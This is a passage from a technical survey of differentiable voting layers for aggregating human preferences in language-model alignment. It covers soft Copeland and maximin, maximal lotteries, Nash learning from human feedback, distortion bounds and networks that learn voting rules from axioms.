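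Sometimes the network needs a definite winner, for instance to decide which response to show. The usual trick is a *straight-through gradient*, which uses the hard result in the forward pass and the soft layer's derivative in the backward pass. In code, the output is

hard + soft − stop(soft),

where stop(·) tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in value, and the first of them supplies the gradient.

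The forward and backward passes can then implement different voting rules. If the forward pass uses hard Copeland and the backward pass uses κ = 1, the layer returns C as the five voters' winner, but its gradients come from a function that ranks A first. Developers who use the trick should check that the soft and hard layers give the same winner on typical profiles.

Paulus and colleagues also describe a problem with multiplying straight-through functions together. Suppose a layer tests whether an alternative is a Condorcet winner by multiplying its results against all its opponents, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the five-voter example, B loses both its contests. If the developer applies the straight-through trick to each contest separately, the derivative for B against C is multiplied by B's hard result against A, which is zero, and the derivative for B against A is likewise multiplied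 by zero. B therefore gets no gradient. Applying the trick once, to the whole product, solves this.

### Cost

For n voters and m alternatives, the layer makes n · m(m − 1)/2 soft comparisons. A thousand voters and four responses require 6,000 of them, which is negligible computation compared with running a language model. Most of the effort in using a voting layer goes into obtaining the thousand people's scores. Soft sorting becomes slow only for long lists. On a list of 4,096 numbers, Paulus and colleagues measured 37 milliseconds for NeuralSort and 1 millisecond for a sorting network, which passes the numbers through a fixed sequence of soft swaps. The sorting network took about four times as long as an ordinary sort.

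### Which properties survive smoothing

An and Du suggest building axioms into the architecture where possible, because soft constraints "may fail silently". Some properties of the voting layer do hold by construction, at every setting of τ and κ:

- *Anonymity*, meaning that exchanging two voters' scores changes nothing, holds if the weights are equal.
- *Neutrality* holds because every alternative has the same formula.
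- Pareto optimality holds for the first four rules in the table of formulas, if all weights are positive.

To see why Pareto optimality holds, suppose every voter scores *a* above *b*. Then every voter gives a larger soft vote to *a* than to *b* against any third alternative, and gives *a* more than half a vote against *b*. So all of *a*'s shares are higher than *b*'s corresponding shares, and the Borda, Copeland and maximin formulas all increase with those shares. For plurality, each voter's softmax assigns more weight to *a* than to *b*.

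This argument depends on the exact form of the soft minimum. The logarithmic version in the table can fall below the true minimum, which is why C scores 0.53 and not 0.60. A *Boltzmann* average, which weights each result by e^(−η/μ), stays within the range of its inputs, and *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) uses Boltzmann averages in one of its approximation results for that reason. But a Boltzmann average can rise when one of its inputs falls. At μ = 0.1, if A lost a little of its unanimous support against B, A's score would rise, because that result would get more weight while still being far above A's worst result. This is a serious fault in a voting rule, and the logarithmic version avoids it.

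Condorcet consistency, pairwise majority consistency, and the principle that everyone has exactly one vote per pair hold only in the sharp limit. Away from that limit, a voter with large score gaps has more influence than one with small gaps, even though the rule is anonymous and its formula treats both alike. Reaching the limit requires both a small τ and a large κ, which, as usual, makes the gradient less useful for training. A useful check is to apply the hard rule to the same scores and record how often the winner differs.

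### Where the voters' scores come from

The most direct way to get per-voter scores is to train a full reward model for each voter, which is practical for a handful of principles or groups but not for thousands of people. A design that takes less compute runs one shared network, the *backbone*, once on each response, however many people vote on it, and adds a small output layer, or *reward head*, for each voter. A new head still has thousands of parameters if the backbone's output has thousands of dimensions, and most annotators don't provide enough comparisons to fit that many.

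*Low-rank reward models* get by with much less. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a version called LoRe. It trains K shared reward heads V_1, …, V_K and represents voter v by K numbers u_v,1, …, u_v,K:

s_v(a) = Σ_k u_v,k · V_k(a).

Training fits the heads and each annotator's K numbers together, making the recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The data must record who made each comparison. Once the heads are fixed, adding a person requires estimating only K numbers, and Freedman cites a result that ten comparisons can be enough.

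LoRe requires each person's weights on the K heads to be non-negative and add up to 1. If all K heads score a above b, every voter prefers a, so people can differ over how much they care about a quality but not over whether it is good. Freedman drops this restriction, so one person can value what another dislikes.

Shared heads also let a gradient from one voter affect others. The layer may send its gradient through a single hesitant voter, but any change to V_k alters the scores of every voter who gives that head some weight. Fixing the heads and training only the personal numbers confines the change to that one voter.

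The *crowd layer* from *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) is similar, but works in the opposite direction. It adjusts one shared prediction for each annotator's reliability and biases, so the network can learn directly from everyone's labels. This models disagreement as distortion of a common answer, whereas a voting layer combines the voters' scores and accepts each as legitimate.

### Few systems train through the vote

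As of late 2026, no published system appears to train individual voters' reward models through a Borda, Copeland or maximin layer. The components exist, but developers have combined them in other ways.

The nearest working example is a plurality vote among classifiers. *Differentiable Model Selection for Ensemble Learning* (2022) trains a network to choose which classifiers vote on each input. It adds up the chosen classifiers' softmax outputs, as in the plurality formula above, and the classification loss trains the selection network through that sum. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* comes closest for majority-based rules. It turns a matrix of pairwise win probabilities into smooth scores for membership in the *top cycle* and the *uncovered set*, two sets from voting theory. The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. The uncovered set contains the alternatives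 that beat every other alternative directly or through one intermediate. The paper proves that its scores are differentiable when a network predicts the probabilities, but its method starts from those probabilities rather than from separate voters.

Systems with separate voters do not pass gradients back through the vote. *BalancedDPO* (2025) trains an image generator on pairs of images. Several reward models vote on each pair, and the sign of the total determines which image counts as preferred. This majority label is not used to train the reward models. Freedman's personalised reward models rank candidate responses, and a hard voting rule picks one after training. *CSPF* (2026) feeds signals from fixed reward models into a trained output layer and compares this with averaging their scores, but does not use a voting rule.

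A language model's responses consist of discrete words, so developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which needs only the value of a reward, not its derivative. They can therefore use a hard Copeland score as the reward without smoothing it. A differentiable layer is useful when something before the vote has to learn from the result, such as the voter weights or an image generator whose output can change continuously.

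Training the voters' models this way is riskier. Suppose a developer trains the layer to reproduce the decisions of a human panel, and the panel chooses A where the five voters' models elect C. The smallest correction is to lower the C-voters' scores for C, because those scores are near a tie. The layer's output then matches the panel's decision, but the models misrepresent what the C-voters want. To prevent this, the developer can freeze the voters' models, or keep fitting them to each person's own comparisons while the layer trains.

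Fixed formulas like these cover only rules that are easy to write as a function of shares or ranks. Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries require the layer to solve an optimisation problem. *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) replaces the formula with a network that learns the rule from examples.

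## Rules that need a solver inside the layer

A layer that implements Kemeny's rule or maximal lotteries has to run a solver in the forward pass. Maximal lotteries are the probability distributions over candidates that no other distribution beats on average. The backward pass then needs the derivative of the solver's output with respect to the votes.

### The lottery as a game

A maximal lottery is an optimal randomised strategy in a two-player game where each player names an alternative. If the first player names a and the second names b, the first gains M(a,b), the majority margin of a over b, and the second loses the same amount. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee an average gain above zero. A maximal lottery guarantees an average gain of at least zero, whatever the opponent names. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development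 to Peter Fishburn, and note that a linear program can compute a maximal lottery.

Suppose the majorities form a cycle, with A ahead of B by 0.1, B ahead of C by 0.2, and C ahead of A by 0.3. The lottery then has to break even against each alternative:

- against A: 0.3·p(C) − 0.1·p(B) = 0;
- against B: 0.1·p(A) − 0.2·p(C) = 0;
- against C: 0.2·p(B) − 0.3·p(A) = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so A gets 1/3, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/6. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the most because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Kemeny and maximin would elect B outright, and Copeland would declare a three-way tie.

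If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on it. The Condorcet winner beats every other alternative, so always choosing it never loses. Any lottery that gives some probability to another alternative loses on average to the Condorcet winner, so it can't be maximal.

For the twenty voters on whom Copeland's and Kemeny's rules disagreed, the maximal lottery gives B, C and E a probability of one third each. Copeland's winner, A, gets zero because it loses to E by too wide a margin, 17 to 3. E is Kemeny's winner but gets only a third, because B, C and E beat one another in a cycle of equal margins.

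### Differentiating the exact solution

*Implicit differentiation* computes gradients using only the equations that the solver's answer satisfies, regardless of how the solver found it. If a margin changes slightly, the probabilities must change so that the equations still hold, and solving one set of linear equations gives that change. *OptNet* (2017) builds network layers this way for quadratic programs, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any optimum of such a problem.

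In the cycle, raising A's margin over B from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers A's probability by about 0.006 and B's by about 0.008, and raises C's by about 0.014. Extra support for A makes A less likely because A becomes a better reply to B, so the lottery gives more probability to C, which beats A. With an exact lottery layer, a network trained to make A more likely may therefore learn to predict that fewer people prefer A to B. Under Borda, Copeland and maximin, extra support never lowers an alternative's score.

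The exact lottery can also change abruptly. As A's margin over B shrinks towards zero, the lottery approaches 40% for A and 60% for B. Once a majority prefers B to A, B is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, so A drops from 40% to zero. At the tie itself, every lottery that gives A between 0 and 40% and B the rest is maximal, and which one the solver returns is arbitrary. Beyond the tie, the lottery is constant, so the gradient is zero.

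*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) lists the standard conditions for a solution to be differentiable. One is that the set of active constraints is stable, which here means that a small change in the inputs does not add an alternative to the lottery or remove one. The tie violates this condition.

The linear equations are trivial to solve for four responses. *Alternating Differentiation for Optimization Layers* (2022) reports that differentiating the KKT conditions directly does not scale to large problems, but a vote over a handful of sampled responses is a small problem.

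### Smoothing the game

In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) built a network layer that solves zero-sum games. They rejected exact equilibria because these can change abruptly when payoffs change slightly, may not be unique, and can give some actions zero probability. Their layer instead rewards each player for randomness, measured by entropy. This produces a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some probability.

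For a voting game with output temperature T, the equilibrium satisfies

p(a) ∝ exp[(Mp)(a)/T],

where (Mp)(a) = Σ_b M(a,b)·p(b) is the average margin of a against the lottery. The lottery appears on both sides, so a solver is still necessary. Ling and colleagues use Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the equations. For the voting game, the backward pass solves a similar system once:

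[diag(1/p) − M/T]·dp + c·1 = (dM)·p/T, with the entries of dp adding up to zero.

Here dM is a small change in the margins, dp is the resulting change in the lottery, and the constant c keeps the total probability at 1. The system always has exactly one solution, so the smoothed lottery has a gradient everywhere, even at ties.

The amount of smoothing matters a good deal. For the cycle, solving the equations numerically gives the following.

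| T | A | B | C | Change in A's probability per unit of margin over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | +0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.36 |
| Exact lottery | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.56 |

At high temperatures the lottery is nearly uniform, and its small deviations follow Borda's order, so more support for A raises A's probability. As the temperature falls, the layer approaches the true maximal lottery, and more support for A lowers A's probability. In this example, a developer therefore can't have both a gradient with the intuitive sign and a close approximation to the rule.

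For the five voters of the running example, the Borda winner A still has a slight lead at T = 1. As T falls, the Condorcet winner C overtakes A at T ≈ 0.87 and gets 83% at T = 0.1. Ling and colleagues fix their equivalent of T at 1, which smooths majority margins too much because they never exceed 1.

One of their experiments uses rock, paper, scissors with unequal payoffs, the same game as a majority cycle with unequal margins. The payoffs depended on two observed features, and the network had to learn that dependence from the players' moves alone. Its predictions improved greatly with more data, but with about 200 examples they sometimes diverged from the true values. A later paper, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019), reports solvers several orders of magnitude faster.

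Ling and colleagues also point out that many different payoff matrices have the same equilibrium. For instance, tripling all three margins in the cycle leaves the exact lottery unchanged. A network trained only to reproduce collective decisions therefore can't learn how large the majorities were. It needs individual comparisons as well.

### Unrolling the solver

A developer can avoid the linear system by running a fixed number of solver steps as ordinary network operations and letting the software differentiate through all of them. For the smoothed lottery, a suitable step is

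log p_new = (1 − α)·log p + α·(Mp)/T + constant,

with step size α. At α = 1 and T = 0.1, the iterates for the cycle circle around the solution without settling. Smaller steps converge, but sharper lotteries need many more of them. Near the solution, the best fixed step size reduces the error a thousandfold in about 22 steps at T = 0.1, and in about 1,400 at T = 0.01.

Unrolling requires the software to store every solver step for the backward pass, and if the solver stops early, the gradient is that of the unfinished answer. According to *SDPRLayers* (2024), which applies differentiable optimisation to robotics, earlier methods such as unrolling are less accurate, run slower or use more memory than implicit differentiation. For small votes, unrolling is attractive mainly because it is easy to code.

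### Noise around an exact solver, and a Kemeny layer

Implicit differentiation doesn't work for Kemeny's rule because a ranking can't change by a small amount. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) avoids this problem without changing the solver. It adds random noise to the solver's input, runs the solver many times, and averages the outputs. The average changes smoothly with the input, even though each output is discrete.

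The method suits problems whose objective is linear in the input, such as Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that maximises the sum of M(a,b) over all pairs with a above b. For the cycle, the ranking B, C, A scores 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4, while C, A, B scores 0.2 and A, B, C scores 0. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each margin, the solver returns B, C, A in about 73% of runs, C, A, B in 22% and A, B, C in 5%. A forward Kemeny layer outputs these frequencies. It works on the pooled margins, whereas the smooth Kemeny loss compares the model's scores with one vote at a time.

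If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ε, the developer can estimate the derivative of an average output with respect to a margin by multiplying each run's output by the noise added to that margin, averaging the products, and dividing by ε². In the example, B's probability of coming first falls at a rate of about 2.4 per unit of A's margin over B. Estimating this rate to within about 10% with the plain average takes roughly 900 runs. That requires little computation for four responses, which have 24 possible rankings, but ten responses have 3.6 million. Less noise brings the layer closer to Kemeny's rule, but then nearly every run returns the same ranking and the gradient vanishes.

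If the training data include the correct collective ranking, the Fenchel–Young loss described earlier is a better option. Its gradient is again the average noisy output minus the target, with no division by ε², so the estimates are much less noisy. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) gives the conditions on the noise: zero mean, a finite first moment and a positive, differentiable density.

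A developer could also add noise to the margins before computing a maximal lottery, and average the lotteries from several noise draws. This smooths the jump at a tie, but the average is generally not a maximal lottery for the original votes.

### Training the language model as the lottery

All these layers choose among a few listed responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same game to everything a language model could write. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The policy then learns to win these comparisons against another policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the ideal result is the maximal lottery, if people who are indifferent choose at random.

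Here the language model itself is the lottery over responses, and training it does the solver's job, so no gradient has to pass through an equilibrium. In each step, the current policy generates one response and an opponent generates another. The reward is the preference model's output for that pair minus ½, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

If the policy plays only against its current self, it may keep cycling instead of converging. In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues instead use an opponent between the current policy and the starting model, obtained by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. They prove that, with a penalty of strength λ, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(λ²(N+1)) after N steps of an idealised version of the algorithm. At λ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The guarantee covers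 the final policy and not just an average of past ones, so users don't need to store old copies of a large model.

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but it also changes the voting rule. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium. If the starting model is uniform, this equilibrium is the smoothed lottery above with T = 2λ. Otherwise, each starting probability multiplies the corresponding exponential. For example, if the starting model gives A 90% and B and C 5% each, then with the five voters and λ = 0.05, A still gets 71% and the Condorcet winner C gets only 29%.

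Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD model to a conventionally trained one in 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play reached 49%, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model reached 15%. They say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is superior, because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality. The experiment also doesn't test voting, since a single judge model stands in for the whole population.

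*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the voting rule directly, though on a tiny problem. It trains copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons per experiment.

| Synthetic voters | Standard training | Self-play training |
|---|---|---|
| The five voters, three colours | nearly always A | nearly always C |
| The same voters without B | nearly always C | nearly always C |
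| A cycle with equal majorities | always one arbitrary colour | each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows are good evidence that the two methods implement different voting rules in a real language model. The cycle is weaker evidence because its maximal lottery is uniform, so a policy that had only learned to spread its answers evenly would look the same. A cycle with unequal margins, like the one above, would have been a stronger test.

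### How much average welfare the lottery guarantees

As the Pell Grant example showed, a voting rule that uses only comparisons can miss what is best on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad the result can get. In its model, each person assigns every response a private value u between 0 and 1, and prefers a to b with probability σ(γ(u(a) − u(b))). At γ = 1, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time, and at γ = 5, over 99% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method delivers.

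Given unlimited comparisons, maximal lotteries have a distortion of

(γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

which is 1.08 at γ = 1 and 2.53 at γ = 5. The proof is short. Because σ is curved but lies between two straight lines, the share of people who prefer a to b exceeds ½ by at most γ(L·U(a) − ℓ·U(b)). Here U is the average value of a response, L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and γ. The lottery at least breaks even against every alternative, including the one with the highest average value. So L·U(lottery) must be at least ℓ·U(best), and the ratio of the two values is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above.

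Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee less distortion if each person supplies only one comparison. In their example, a few people love one response while everyone else slightly prefers the others, in proportions that split the votes evenly between every pair of responses. The data then don't show which response the minority loves.

The best bound they prove for Borda is the square of the lottery's, or 6.4 at γ = 5. Borda's true worst case is worse than the lottery's, and at least about twice as bad when γ is large. The gap widens when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. The lottery keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy at the same distance, whereas the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with γ. This can happen if annotators mostly compared two responses, a and b, with a third that the starting model almost never produces. The reward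 scores then rank a and b by how often each beat the third response, while the lottery uses the direct comparison between a and b.

These are worst-case results about averages, and the bound grows without limit as people's choices become more consistent. A rule that does well on average can also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, computed lotteries from simulated comparisons based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They measured distortion separately in six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 for the population-wide lottery, compared with 1.12 for serving a coffee at random. Their method, which gives different lotteries to people in different groups, lowered it to 1.08. Using it requires knowing each user's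 groups, which might be possible for a chatbot with user accounts but would not be for an anonymous one.

### Living without a score

The main advantage of a lottery is that it represents cycles instead of breaking them arbitrarily. Munos and colleagues add that inside a nearly balanced cycle, a small change in the population changes the lottery only slightly, whereas a reward-trained policy can switch completely from one response to another. This holds inside the cycle but not at its border, where A's share dropped from 40% to zero.

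In return, the developer gives up the reward model's single score per response. The nearest substitute is a response's average margin against the lottery, but that is zero for every response the exact lottery can select, so it can't rank them. Comparing all pairs of sixteen candidate responses takes 120 calls to a preference model, while scoring them takes sixteen calls to a reward model. The output is also random, so two users with the same question may get different answers. When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other answer to whichever one a user got.

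Exact copies of a response only share its probability, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. Then A′, a light rewording of A, joins the candidates. 49 voters rank A′, A, B; 49 rank B, A′, A; and two rank A, B, A′. A still beats B by 51 to 49, but B beats A′ by the same margin, and A′ beats A by 98 to 2. The maximal lottery now gives B 96%, and A and A′ 2% each, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B and only two rank B between A and A′.

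## Networks that learn the voting rule

A developer who doesn't know which voting rule to use, or can't compute it fast enough, can train a network to map profiles to winners. The developer can train it to match the winners a known rule picks, or to optimize for a goal such as high welfare or few violated axioms.

### Imitating the classical rules

Anil and Bao trained networks to predict the winners of five voting rules from the voters' rankings. The networks treat the voters as a set, so the order of the voters does not affect the output. In the simplest design, DeepSets, one network turns each ranking into a list of numbers, a pooling step combines the lists (for instance by adding them up), and a second network turns the result into a score for each alternative. In the Set Transformer, the rankings also interact before pooling. Each network had about ten million parameters and trained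 on about 20 million synthetic elections, with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 alternatives. Elections for Kemeny's rule had at most ten alternatives because its winners take long to compute.

| Rule | Set Transformer | DeepSets | Ordinary network | Set Transformer with 150–199 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 99% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Kemeny | 94% | 89% | 76% | 92% |
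| Copeland | 82% | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| Maximin | 80% | 78% | 75% | 74% |

The last column shows that the networks perform well on electorates larger than any in training. Rules based on pairwise contests are harder to imitate than rules based on positions. Consistent with this, Anil and Bao cite a theoretical result that positional rules can be learned from relatively few examples, whereas pairwise rules can take exponentially many.

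On real rankings of films, sushi and puzzles, every network matched every rule at least 96% of the time. This is limited evidence that the networks learned the individual rules, because if most real elections have a clear winner, the five rules will usually agree, and a network that had learned only Borda would do well too. Networks can drift towards Borda even when trained on another rule. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Burka and colleagues trained a network on plurality winners with seven voters and three alternatives. The network agreed with Borda in 95% of elections and with plurality in only 86%.

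*DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) made the task easier by summarising each profile before giving it to the network. It tested three tables as inputs: how many voters put each alternative in each position, the share of voters who prefer one alternative to the other in each pair, and only the majority result for each pair. The size of these tables does not depend on the number of voters, so a network with about 100,000 parameters was enough. The network outputs a probability for each alternative, and training minimises the absolute difference between these probabilities and the rule's lottery, which splits ties evenly. The training data were 100,000 random profiles, each with 44 voters and eleven alternatives.

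| Rule | Positions | Preference shares | Majorities | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 99.9% | 28.9% | 35.5% | 99.7% |
| Borda | 8.6% | 93.4% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Copeland | 55.2% | 8.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximin | 72.0% | 79.0% | 90.2% | 91.3% |

With eleven alternatives, guessing is right about 9% of the time, so the networks did no better than chance at learning Borda from positions or Copeland from preference shares, although each input contains all the information needed to compute the rule. Borda points, for example, are a weighted sum of the position counts, but gradient descent did not find that sum.

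Matone and colleagues point out that their 100% for Copeland beats Anil and Bao's 83%, but the elections differed in size. The hard part of the calculation was also already complete in the table of majorities, so the network only had to add up each row, which a fixed formula does without training.

The input also determines whether such a network can serve as a forward voting layer. Soft votes can supply the preference shares, and soft sorting can supply the positions, so gradients can reach the voters' models through either. The majority table works best for Copeland, but it is a step function and blocks the gradient, so the voters' models can't be trained through it.

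### Rules trained for welfare

Anil and Bao also trained networks to find the alternative with the highest welfare. They drew random utilities that summed to 1 for each voter and showed the networks only the resulting rankings. When all utility profiles were equally likely, the Set Transformer picked the alternative with the highest total utility 68% of the time, compared with 56% for Borda and 42% for plurality. With a welfare measure that also penalises inequality, the Set Transformer was right 66% of the time and Borda 58%.

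The best rule for total utility is already known to be a positional rule that scores each place by the average utility of the alternatives ranked there. With three alternatives and equally likely utility profiles, these averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, which is equivalent to giving three points for first place, one for second and none for third. Under this rule, A and C tie with nine points each in the running example with five voters.

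The assumed distribution of utilities breaks the tie between A and C. Anil and Bao drew utilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter is 1 in the case above. At 0.5, voters tend to care mostly about their favourite, so first place is worth more and C wins. At 2, their utilities are more even and A wins. A network trained for welfare would therefore choose between A and C based on an assumption about how strongly voters feel, which their rankings don't reveal.

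### Right winners, broken axioms

A network trained to reproduce a voting rule's winners may not satisfy the rule's axioms. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained an ordinary network, a convolutional network and a word-embedding network on the winners of plurality, Borda and Copeland, with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives. The convolutional network processes the profile like an image. The word-embedding network turns each ranking into a vector and averages the vectors over the voters, which makes it anonymous by construction.

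To test neutrality, they randomly renamed the alternatives 50 times per profile and checked whether the winners' names changed accordingly. A profile counted as a violation if any of the 50 renamings failed this check. Plurality always satisfies neutrality, but the word-embedding network trained on it violated neutrality in 19.5% of profiles and returned the wrong winners in 4.6%.

The size of this gap partly reflects how strict the test is. If the network made independent errors on 4.6% of the renamed profiles, about 90% of the original profiles would fail at least once in 50 attempts. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of profiles, probably the close elections. Even so, in nearly a fifth of profiles the winner depended on the order in which the alternatives were listed. When the alternatives are responses to a prompt, that order could be an arbitrary result of how the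 software stored the responses.

An and Du suggest that abrupt changes in the winner contribute to the gap. Axioms also often matter only in rare profiles that the training data may not include. Many axioms relate the outcomes of different profiles, but ordinary training evaluates the network on one profile at a time.

Adding training examples doesn't solve the neutrality problem. Hornischer and Terzopoulou added copies of the training profiles with the alternatives renamed, but these improved neutrality no more reliably than the same number of fresh profiles. The copies did reduce the need for fresh profiles, since two of the three kinds of network were about as accurate with 10% fresh profiles and 90% renamed copies as with only fresh ones.

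### Turning an axiom into a loss

The alternative is to penalise violations directly. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's method, the network gives each alternative a a raw output z(a) and elects every alternative for which σ(z(a)) is above ½. Their loss for Pareto optimality is

L = Σ σ(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs (a,b) such that every voter prefers a to b. For the five voters, the only such pair is A over B, so the loss is σ(z(B)). It is 0.5 when z(B) is 0 and 0.02 when z(B) is −4, so gradient descent pushes B out of the set of winners. The network could also get a low loss by electing nobody, and another term penalises that.

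Testing Arrow's independence condition, that other alternatives should not matter, requires comparing profiles. The loss for this condition picks two alternatives, say A and C, and shuffles each voter's ranking at random without changing the order of those two. It then penalises any change in the network's outputs for A and C. Borda's rule would do badly on this loss because moving B can change the winner.

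Hornischer and Terzopoulou then trained networks on axiom losses alone, with no rule to imitate. The best was a word-embedding network trained only to produce a winner, satisfy Pareto optimality and elect the Condorcet winner. To make it exactly neutral, they averaged its outputs over all 120 orders of the five alternatives. They used random profiles to compare it with known rules, including Stable Voting, a recent rule based on majority margins. All the rules in the table passed every test of anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality.

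| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | Satisfies independence | Average over five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from axioms | 96.8% | 45.9% | 88.5% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Borda | 93.8% | 37.7% | 86.3% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.5% | 85.7% |

The learned rule is about as good as the best of the known rules, though it came slightly behind Stable Voting on two of the other three distributions of profiles. It is also new, since it disagrees with each known rule in at least 9% of profiles. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect score, so developers have to choose which violations to accept. This network sometimes passes over a Condorcet winner, and satisfies independence more often in return. With longer training it elected the Condorcet winner in every test profile, but satisfied independence in only 38.5% of them. The average in the last column weights all five axioms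 equally, which few developers would do on reflection.

Matone and colleagues used an axiom loss to repair rules that their networks had already learned. Under some rules, voters can get a result they prefer by staying at home, which is known as the *no-show paradox*. Let Q be the network's lottery when everyone votes and P its lottery when voter v abstains. The loss for voter v is

max over k of [P(v's top k alternatives) − Q(v's top k alternatives)],

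or zero if this is negative. It is positive if abstaining would give the voter a better chance of getting one of their top k alternatives, for some k. The loss for a profile is the largest over its voters. The paper prints P and Q the other way round, which would penalise votes for helping the people who cast them. This is presumably a slip, because the learned Borda rule, under which votes do help, scored zero.

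Fine-tuning reduced this loss to zero, to four decimal places, for all eight rules on 1,056 test profiles. For Copeland, the loss had been 0.22, and the network still followed the rule closely after fine-tuning. But as Matone and colleagues note, with at least four alternatives and twelve voters, no rule can both elect every Condorcet winner and avoid the paradox. The network must therefore either pass over some Condorcet winners or still have the paradox in profiles that were not tested.

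Two other results suggest that the loss should be used with caution. Fine-tuning moved the plurality network noticeably away from plurality, even though plurality never has the paradox. The network for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, had a perfect score before fine-tuning, but it picked the right winner only about 11% of the time. It had barely learned to respond to the votes, and voters have no reason to abstain if their votes don't affect the outcome.

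### How often rules break axioms

An axiom that a rule violates in theory may rarely matter in practice. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, therefore measure an *axiom violation rate*, the share of axiom-profile combinations in which the rule violates the axiom. They study committee elections with 50 voters and five to seven alternatives. For each training profile, they search exhaustively for the committee that violates the fewest of thirteen axioms, and they train a network to predict it.

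With seven alternatives, the network's violation rate was 1.7%, compared with 2.1% for Borda, 23.7% for random committees and 0.9% for the best possible choice. Its lead over Borda comes entirely from one axiom, the committee version of the Condorcet criterion, which the network violated in 1.5% of profiles and Borda in 12.5%. On the other twelve axioms, Borda averaged 1.3% and the network 1.7%. A developer who cared less about that criterion would do better with Borda, which needs no training.

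Violation rates also depend on the electorate. On real elections from PrefLib, the network's rate was 10.2%, compared with 30.3% for random committees. Hornischer and Terzopoulou note that the distribution of profiles matters here, where the network learns from a dataset of good outcomes, but made little difference when they optimised the axioms directly.

### Training against strategic voters

Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, represent an election as a graph with a node for each voter and each alternative. The connection between a voter and an alternative carries that voter's score for it. The network repeatedly updates every node from its neighbours, using the same functions everywhere, so it treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. It also works for any number of alternatives. After training on elections with at most 50 voters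 and ten alternatives, it imitated Borda perfectly and plurality with 92% accuracy on elections with 100 voters and 20 alternatives.

The voting network trains against a second network that plays the voters. The second network receives the voters' true utilities and chooses the scores they report. It learns to make each voter's report as profitable as possible for that voter, while the voting network stays fixed and the other voters' reports get no gradient. The reports have to stay within a fixed range or budget, so no voter gains influence by inflating all their scores. The voting network learns to maximise true welfare from the reported scores.

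This training can limit the damage from strategic voting but can't eliminate it. With three or more alternatives, any deterministic rule that allows each of them to win can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship. The training also doesn't protect against strategies that the second network never discovered. Attackers may need little information. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite experiments by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit in which networks learned to manipulate every rule tested, knowing only which alternative won each pairwise contest.

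### What holds by construction

| Design | Anonymous | Neutral | Handles more alternatives than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Copeland layer | yes, with equal weights | yes | needs no training |
| Anil and Bao's set networks | yes | no | no |
| Matone and colleagues' network | yes | no | no |
| Hornischer and Terzopoulou's word-embedding network | yes | only with averaging over all orders | no |
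| Li and colleagues' graph network | yes | yes | yes |

Averaging over all orders is practical for five alternatives but hardly for ten.

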